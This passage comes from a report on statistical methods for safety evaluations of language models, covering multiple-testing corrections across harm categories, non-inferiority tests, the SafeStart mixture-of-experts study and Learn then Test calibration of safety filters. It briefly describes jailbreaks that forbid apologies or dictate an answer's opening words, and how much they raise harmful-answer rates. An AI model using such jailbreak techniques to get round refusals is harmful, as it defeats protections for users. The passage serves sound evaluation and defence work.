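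| Test | All ten rise from 2% to 3%, no correlation | All ten rise from 2% to 3%, correlation 0.3 | One rises from 2% to 6%, nine unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests with Bonferroni | 46% | 35% | 76% |
| Largest rise | 46% | 37% | 76% |
| Hotelling's T² | 55% | 15% | 56% |
| Pooled total | 94% | 51% | 39% |

The test of the largest rise is hardly better than Bonferroni here, because the correlations are weak. As correlations get stronger, the test's threshold falls from 2.57 standard errors towards the 1.645 of a single test, while Bonferroni's stays at 2.58. Corrections like Bonferroni can therefore be needlessly strict when comparisons are strongly correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists Bonferroni among the familiar corrections that people apply even when comparisons are strongly dependent because they share test items.

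### When pooling hides a grave rise

In the last column of the table, one harm has become three times as common, which would be a serious decline if the harm were self-harm advice. The total number of failures rises only from about 100 to 120, so the pooled test misses the decline 61% of the time. The category's own test misses it about 25% of the time, even with the Bonferroni correction.

A pooled test is even less likely to detect the rise in self-harm failures if the new model has improved on other harms. Suppose self-harm failures triple from 2% to 6%, while failures on the other nine harms fall from 2% to 1.5%. The average failure rate then falls from 2% to 1.95%. A larger sample would only strengthen the evidence that the average has improved. Giving self-harm more weight would help, but a big enough improvement on the other harms could still offset the rise.

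A developer who wants to detect both patterns can run the pooled test and the test of the largest rise, each at the 2.5% level. One or both tests will then detect the ten small rises at least about 89% of the time and the single large rise at least about 67% of the time. The overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

### Putting the burden of proof on the new model

Zhang and colleagues compared the "no detected harm" rule with a non-inferiority test, which reverses the null hypothesis. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that this test starts by assuming the new model is worse by more than the agreed margin. The evaluator clears the model only if the confidence bound on the decline lies within that margin. An equivalence test also requires that the model isn't better by more than the margin. Since an improvement is no reason to refuse a model, non-inferiority is usually the right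 choice for a safety clearance.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods, bases the margin on the smallest difference of practical interest or on a tolerance someone has already stated. It also requires the whole 95% interval to lie below the margin, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%, stricter than the 5% used here.

A small test often can't support a useful equivalence margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) ran an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. It did not run one on an official exam of 77 questions, where the margin would have had to be wider. Each question on that exam is worth 1.3 percentage points, so a difference of two questions would exceed a two-point margin.

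Safety tests of rare harms have the same problem. Suppose the old and new models in the ten-category example both fail on 2% of prompts in every category, and the new model passes a category if the test shows that its failure rate has risen by less than one percentage point. With 500 prompts per category, the new model passes any given category about 30% of the time and almost never passes all ten. For a 90% chance of passing all ten, the developer needs about 6,100 prompts per category for each model. But the original 500 per category are usually enough to show that the average failure rate has risen by less than a point, and the new model passes that test 97% of the time.

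Separate margins have the opposite weakness, because a model could get worse by just under one point in all ten categories and still pass in each. Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing the overall change if an overall decline is unacceptable. In the example, the developer could allow a rise of one point in any category but only half a point on average. Requiring the model to pass every test needs no multiplicity correction, by the intersection-union principle. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 slices, adding a correction anyway reduced harmful releases from 2.6% to 0.05%, far below the 5% target, but also blocked more safe models.

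A developer needs to correct for multiple testing when it tests several candidate models and can release any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with candidates that were all slightly past the tolerance. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one harmful candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, the developer could use separate data to choose one candidate and test only that one.

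### The SafeStart study

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to check a safety repair for mixture-of-experts models. These models pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Operators can speed up such a model by running fewer experts per token, and they usually check only whether it remains accurate. The team kept about two thirds of the usual experts and gave the models 472 harmful requests with a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The share of harmful answers rose significantly in three models, by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points, while scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two points.

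The team's repair, SafeStart, runs all the experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then runs fewer experts. To test it, the team collected 889 new requests and set its analysis plan on October 28, 2026, before generating any answers. The original and modified models answered the same requests, and an AI judge labeled each answer safe or harmful. The repair would pass if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the rise in the share of harmful answers was below three percentage points, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

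| Model | Rise with fewer experts | Rise with SafeStart | Upper bound with SafeStart | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | no |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed the equivalence test although its estimated rise was below three points, because the data were also compatible with a rise above three points. On the earlier 472 requests, two of the models had the opposite result. OLMoE's rise of 1.3 points was not statistically significant, but its interval reached 3.2, so the team could not show equivalence. DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed because its interval ended at 2.9, just inside the margin. A result that close to the margin can easily change with a new set of requests.

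The study also shows how correcting for multiple tests can make a significant result nonsignificant. The team planned 21 tests of the effect of using fewer experts, covering seven models and three ways of presenting the requests, and applied Holm's correction. With fewer experts, OLMoE's rate of harmful answers rose by 5.3 points under a jailbreak that dictated the first words of the answer. The p-value was 0.018 before the correction and about 0.19 after it. A second judge also measured a rise of 5.3 points. Part of the rise may be noise, since the unmodified model's rate rose by 2.1 points when the team reran it with the requests in a different order. But a developer who treated the corrected result as clearance would be ignoring a possible decline in safety larger than the study's margin.

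An average would have hidden SafeStart's worst result, on a model called Ling-lite. Harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with the jailbreak that dictates the first words, compared with 6.8 points without the repair. They fell by 1.7 points with the other jailbreak and by 0.2 on plain requests, so the average rise was only 3.5 points.

Individual answers can change even when the total number of harmful answers does not. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran with fewer experts on plain requests, 14 answers turned from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. Rerunning the original model changed only 9 labels in total, so using fewer experts had affected the model's behaviour without changing its overall rate of harmful answers. If the 14 new failures had all concerned one harm, that harm would have become more common while the total stayed the same. The study's claim of no decline covers only the overall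 rate, and the team did not test each harm separately.

The size of the margin also matters. Under the jailbreak that forbids apologies, the three original models gave harmful answers to between 24% and 47% of the 472 requests, so three points is a fairly small increase. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the same margin would allow the failure rate to more than double. The team set the margin after running the first two models in the main evaluation but before the test on new requests.

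### Current guidance for AI evaluations

Recent guidance is better on measuring differences between models than on deciding what difference to accept. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods for two models to any number, using a single statistical model that accounts for shared and clustered questions. In a test of six models on 1,497 questions, the analysis supported claims about which model ranks higher only after it accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Developers who test for declines can use the same estimates, but should compare them with a margin instead of looking for significant differences.

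NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a similar type of statistical model in its 2026 report AI 800-3. The report uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that this type of statistical model often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules and graders for all models they compare, and to consider statistical power when choosing sample sizes. But it does not cover red-team tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, or the interpretation of results. A developer making a no-decline claim about harmful behaviour needs guidance on all three.

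For small tests, Arawjo recommends reporting confidence intervals for the difference between models, and warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. He also warns strongly against running statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores. In his simulations, such tests produced too many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with people.

Pooling can make this problem worse. Suppose a new model discusses harmful topics more openly when it refuses, so the judge wrongly flags an extra 1% of its responses in every category. The measured failure rates rise from 2% to 3%, although the new model is as safe as the old one. The pooled test will report a decline 94% of the time, as it would if the decline were real. A judge that misses more of the new model's failures could also hide a real decline.

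Arawjo proposes correcting the comparison with a sample of human labels, and his software requires at least 15. That is far too few for rare harms. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 15 contains no harmful response about three times in four, so it usually can't show whether the judge misses such responses.

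## Can safeguards be tuned with a guarantee that covers several harms?

Developers usually try many versions of a model, or many settings of a safety filter, and keep one that passes. A guarantee can still cover several harms at once, but only if the test accounts for every version and setting they tried.

### A hundred candidates that all miss the limit

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, and each must have a failure rate below 1% on every harm. Each version gives harmful advice about self-harm in exactly 1% of its responses and never fails in any other way, so none meets the requirement. The developer tests each version on its own set of 299 prompts and accepts it if no response fails.

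This is a valid test, because any one version passes only 5% of the time. But about five of the 100 will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The developer needs only one version to pass, so a false clearance is almost certain. Zhang and colleagues found this in simulated upgrades with 100 candidates.

If the versions answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, the chance is lower, and it drops to 5% if they all behave identically. A developer who doesn't know how similar they are can use a Bonferroni correction and test each version at the 0.05% level. Each version then needs 757 clean responses to pass instead of 299. With 1,000 versions, each needs 986, so a wider search adds fairly little to the testing each version needs. But the stricter test rejects more good versions. A version that fails 0.1% of the time gets through 299 prompts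 without a failure 74% of the time, but through 757 prompts only 47%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck can inflate the winning candidate's score. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang point out that a standard significance test no longer has its stated error rate if the developer picks the best candidate before testing or reuses the same questions across rounds.

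Selection luck can sometimes make a false clearance less likely. Suppose a developer picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains an update of it, and tests on the same questions whether the update is better. The old model's score on those questions is probably too high, so the update has to beat an inflated score. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that reusing the questions keeps the rate of false upgrades within 5% if the developer settled how to train the update before seeing the selection data. Reuse also requires fewer new answers. The old model's answers already exist, so 256 new answers provide 256 comparisons instead of 128. This protection doesn't apply when a developer tests a selected model against a fixed limit, because the lucky score then belongs to the model awaiting clearance.

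### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the correction for many candidates into a general procedure for tuning a model after training. Related methods at the time could tune only one number, and only if the error rate moved in one direction as that number increased. In their main example, they tuned three settings of a program that finds objects in images to control three kinds of error at once.

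The procedure works equally well for a safety filter. Suppose the filter gives every response a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. For each of three harms, the developer wants at most 2% of responses to be harmful and still get through. Before looking at any data, the developer lists five thresholds to try. A judge then labels 1,000 responses for all three harms, and the developer counts the harmful ones that each threshold would let through.

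For each threshold and each harm, the developer calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were 2%. For each threshold, the developer then keeps the largest of the three p-values, which belongs to the harm with the weakest evidence of safety. Finally, the developer corrects for the number of thresholds. With Bonferroni, this means comparing each remaining p-value with 1%, which is 5% divided by the five thresholds.

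| Threshold | Self-harm advice | Hate | Violence | Largest p-value | Below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.006% | yes |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.2% | yes |
| 0.4 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0.5% | yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 2.0% | no |
| 0.6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 6.4% | no |

The developer can be 95% confident that every threshold that passes meets all three limits. They can therefore choose any passing threshold for any reason, even after looking at the same data again. Here they would probably choose 0.4, which blocks the fewest harmless responses.

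The developer could also use the fact that a higher threshold can only let more harmful responses through. In fixed sequence testing, they start with the strictest threshold, test each one at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that fails. The threshold of 0.5 then passes too. This method needs no correction for multiple tests because a false clearance can happen only if the first unsafe threshold passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The developer has to fix the order in advance.

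These tests support the claim that each category of harm stays within its own limit. At a threshold of 0.4, the failures across categories add up to 21, so up to 2.1% of the sampled responses could be harmful in some way. To support a claim about any harm as well, the developer can treat the number of responses with at least one failure as a fourth risk with its own limit.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Learn then Test in Redline, a method for speeding up language models that write blocks of text in parallel. Faster settings make more mistakes, so Redline limits the probability that the standard setting answers a prompt correctly and the faster one doesn't. With a limit of 10% and seven settings to choose from, one model produced 37.5% more text per step on maths problems. With 50 settings the gain was 65.4%, even though testing more settings requires a stricter correction. A rule that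 accepts any setting with nearly the same average accuracy as the standard one can break the 10% limit in most data splits, because newly correct answers offset new mistakes in the average.

A developer could adapt Redline's measure to a no-decline claim by counting the prompts that the old model answered safely and the new one answers harmfully. In the SafeStart study, the developer would have counted the 14 answers that became harmful, even though 14 others became safe.

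### When the harms need a correction too

The developer in the filter example corrects for testing five thresholds but not for testing three harms. A threshold must pass on every harm to be cleared, so the intersection-union principle makes a second correction unnecessary.

The developer does need to correct for the number of harms when making separate claims about each one, for instance that a threshold of 0.5 is safe for self-harm advice but not for violence. Five thresholds and three harms make 15 possible claims, so each must be tested at the 0.33% significance level. To pass at that level, a threshold can have at most eight failures in 1,000 for the harm being tested. The same applies to a developer who publishes a separate upper bound for each harm and wants all the bounds to be correct together.

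Tuning a separate threshold for each harm creates the same need, though it is easier to overlook here. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes a safeguard that calibrates its risk score separately for each harm category on held-out examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) includes a cautious guardrail threshold, set at the lowest score among all known harmful examples so that the guardrail misses none of them.

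That second rule doesn't guarantee anything about new examples by itself, but Wilks's formula for tolerance limits can add a guarantee. With 59 independent harmful examples, the developer can be 95% confident that the guardrail catches at least 95% of similar ones. If the developer does this separately for ten categories, there is about a 39% chance that at least one threshold is too lenient, and no test would reject it, because the procedure sets a threshold for every category whatever the data look like. Using 104 examples per category instead of 59 lowers that chance to below 5%.

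Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of omitting this correction. Their models answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when unsure, and at most 10% of the answers may be wrong in each group of questions. On MMLU-Pro, which they describe as covering 57 academic subjects, dropping the correction raised the share of trials that broke the limit from 0.6% to 14.0%. But the models answered fewer than 2% of the questions, too few for practical use. On a science test with only five groups, no trial broke the limit with or without the correction, and applying it reduced the share of questions answered from 58% to 48%.

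These groups differ from harm categories because a question's subject is fixed before the model answers, while harm categories are different ways the same response can fail. The study is still relevant to safeguards with a separate threshold for each harm, because it set a separate threshold for each group.

### False certification in a clinical study

In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) tune rules that turn a diagnosis from a medical image into an action. They count a harm whenever a severe case gets an inappropriate action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. For each candidate rule, they test whether its diagnoses are reliable and whether its harm rate is low enough, both overall and in subgroups of patients. They split the 5% error allowance equally among all the tests for all the rules.

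To check this, they simulated 100 rules that all had a true harm rate of 1.1%, against a limit of 1%. With five tests per rule, full correction means testing each claim at the 0.01% level. At each sample size, no more than one of 400 repetitions (0.25%) had any rule pass. No rule can pass at that level with fewer than 917 severe cases, so the smaller samples could not have produced a false certification. Without correction, at least one rule would be falsely certified about 98% of the time with 299 severe cases, if the rules' results were independent.

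Reduced correction divides the allowance only by the number of rules, so each claim has to pass at 0.05%. Li and Yu calculate that the chance of any false claim among all 500 could then be as high as 25%, and stress that this is a ceiling, not a predicted rate. The simulation counts only false claims about overall harm, one for each rule, and the ceiling for those 100 claims is 5%. Reduced correction is therefore enough for a developer whose only claim about each candidate is that it meets every limit. Full correction is for developers who, like Li and Yu, also want to certify subgroups separately.

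In the real data, the main obstacle was having too few severe cases, rather than the correction for testing many rules. For chest X-rays, Li and Yu had 2,394 candidate rules and 366 severe cases. Certifying a 1% limit would have taken at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and even a single candidate would have needed 459. In another dataset, a rule made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, but Li and Yu did not certify a harm rate below 5% for that group. The upper bound was 21.6% with the correction and would have been 6.9% without it. A developer with few examples of a grave harm will have the same problem, however they choose the settings.

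Li and Yu also warn that adding candidates after seeing which ones failed would require a new argument for the guarantee. A developer who keeps adjusting a filter and retesting it on the same data until it passes is adding candidates in this way. They could avoid the problem by using new data for each round and dividing the 5% among the rounds in advance.

### Average guarantees in MultiRisk

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tunes several filters that run in sequence. A response reaches each filter only if it passes the ones before it, and the filter it fails determines what happens to it, for example a refusal. The developer gives each filter a budget, and the algorithm sets the thresholds in the same order, making each filter about as strict as its budget allows. The algorithm doesn't need to correct for searching many combinations of thresholds, because a higher threshold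 always makes a filter intervene less.

The budget limits how much a filter intervenes, which the team's test on a language model measured by the unhelpfulness of the refusals each filter triggered. The guarantee therefore does not limit how many harmful responses get through, although Joshi and colleagues call two of the three constraints safety constraints. Suppose every refusal counts equally against the budget, and the budget allows the filters to refuse at most 10% of responses. If 30% of a model's responses are harmful, at least 20% of all its responses will be harmful ones that reach the user.

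MultiRisk's guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, whereas Learn then Test gives high confidence for the particular set the developer has. Suppose a single filter may refuse at most 10% of responses, and the developer calibrates it on 500 responses. MultiRisk would let the filter refuse 49 of them. The true refusal rate would be just under 10% on average, but it would exceed 10% for about 48% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 10%, the developer could let the filter refuse only 38 of the 500.

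The test used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, with answers from a version of Alpaca-7B. Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content, provided two harm scores, one for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, and the other for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own wording. If any score was over its threshold, the user would see a refusal.

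Over ten random splits of the data, the average refusal penalties stayed close to their limits for all three filters. The answers that got through also had a lower total penalty for unhelpfulness than with three versions of Learn then Test, which Joshi and colleagues consider too conservative here because it corrects for multiple testing. A simpler version of MultiRisk with no guarantee did about as well. These results concern refusals and helpfulness, so they don't show how much harm the filters prevented. To limit harm itself, a developer can use Learn then Test and count the harmful responses that get through.

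### When use differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the data the system will handle in use. Learn then Test requires independent samples from the same distribution. MultiRisk requires only that the calibration responses and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order, which is a slightly weaker condition.

Salem and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a set in which half the questions were hard. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix did not change.

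Even 11% is more than the 5% the method was supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Chance variation in the test questions probably contributed. The search may have as well, because the procedure tries 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried.

Changing the prompt can undermine the guarantee as much as changing the questions. When the team switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. A developer who changes a system prompt would likewise have to recalibrate the safety filter.

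The guarantees also depend on accurate labels. Salem and colleagues found that random labeling errors made their method more cautious. When they reversed 10% of the calibration labels, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 8.5%, and no trial exceeded the limit. Most of the answers were correct, so most of the reversed labels marked correct answers as errors.

Mistakes in harm labels often make a safeguard look safer than it is. The GPT-5 grader that Hu and colleagues tested missed just over half of all harms. If a judge misses half of the harmful responses that get past a filter and raises no false alarms, a threshold cleared for a 2% limit could let through 4%. The error would be larger if the judge and the filter missed the same harms, for example because both came from the same model. The judge would then fail to label the harmful responses that the filter let through, and the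 calibration data would show almost no harm at almost any threshold.
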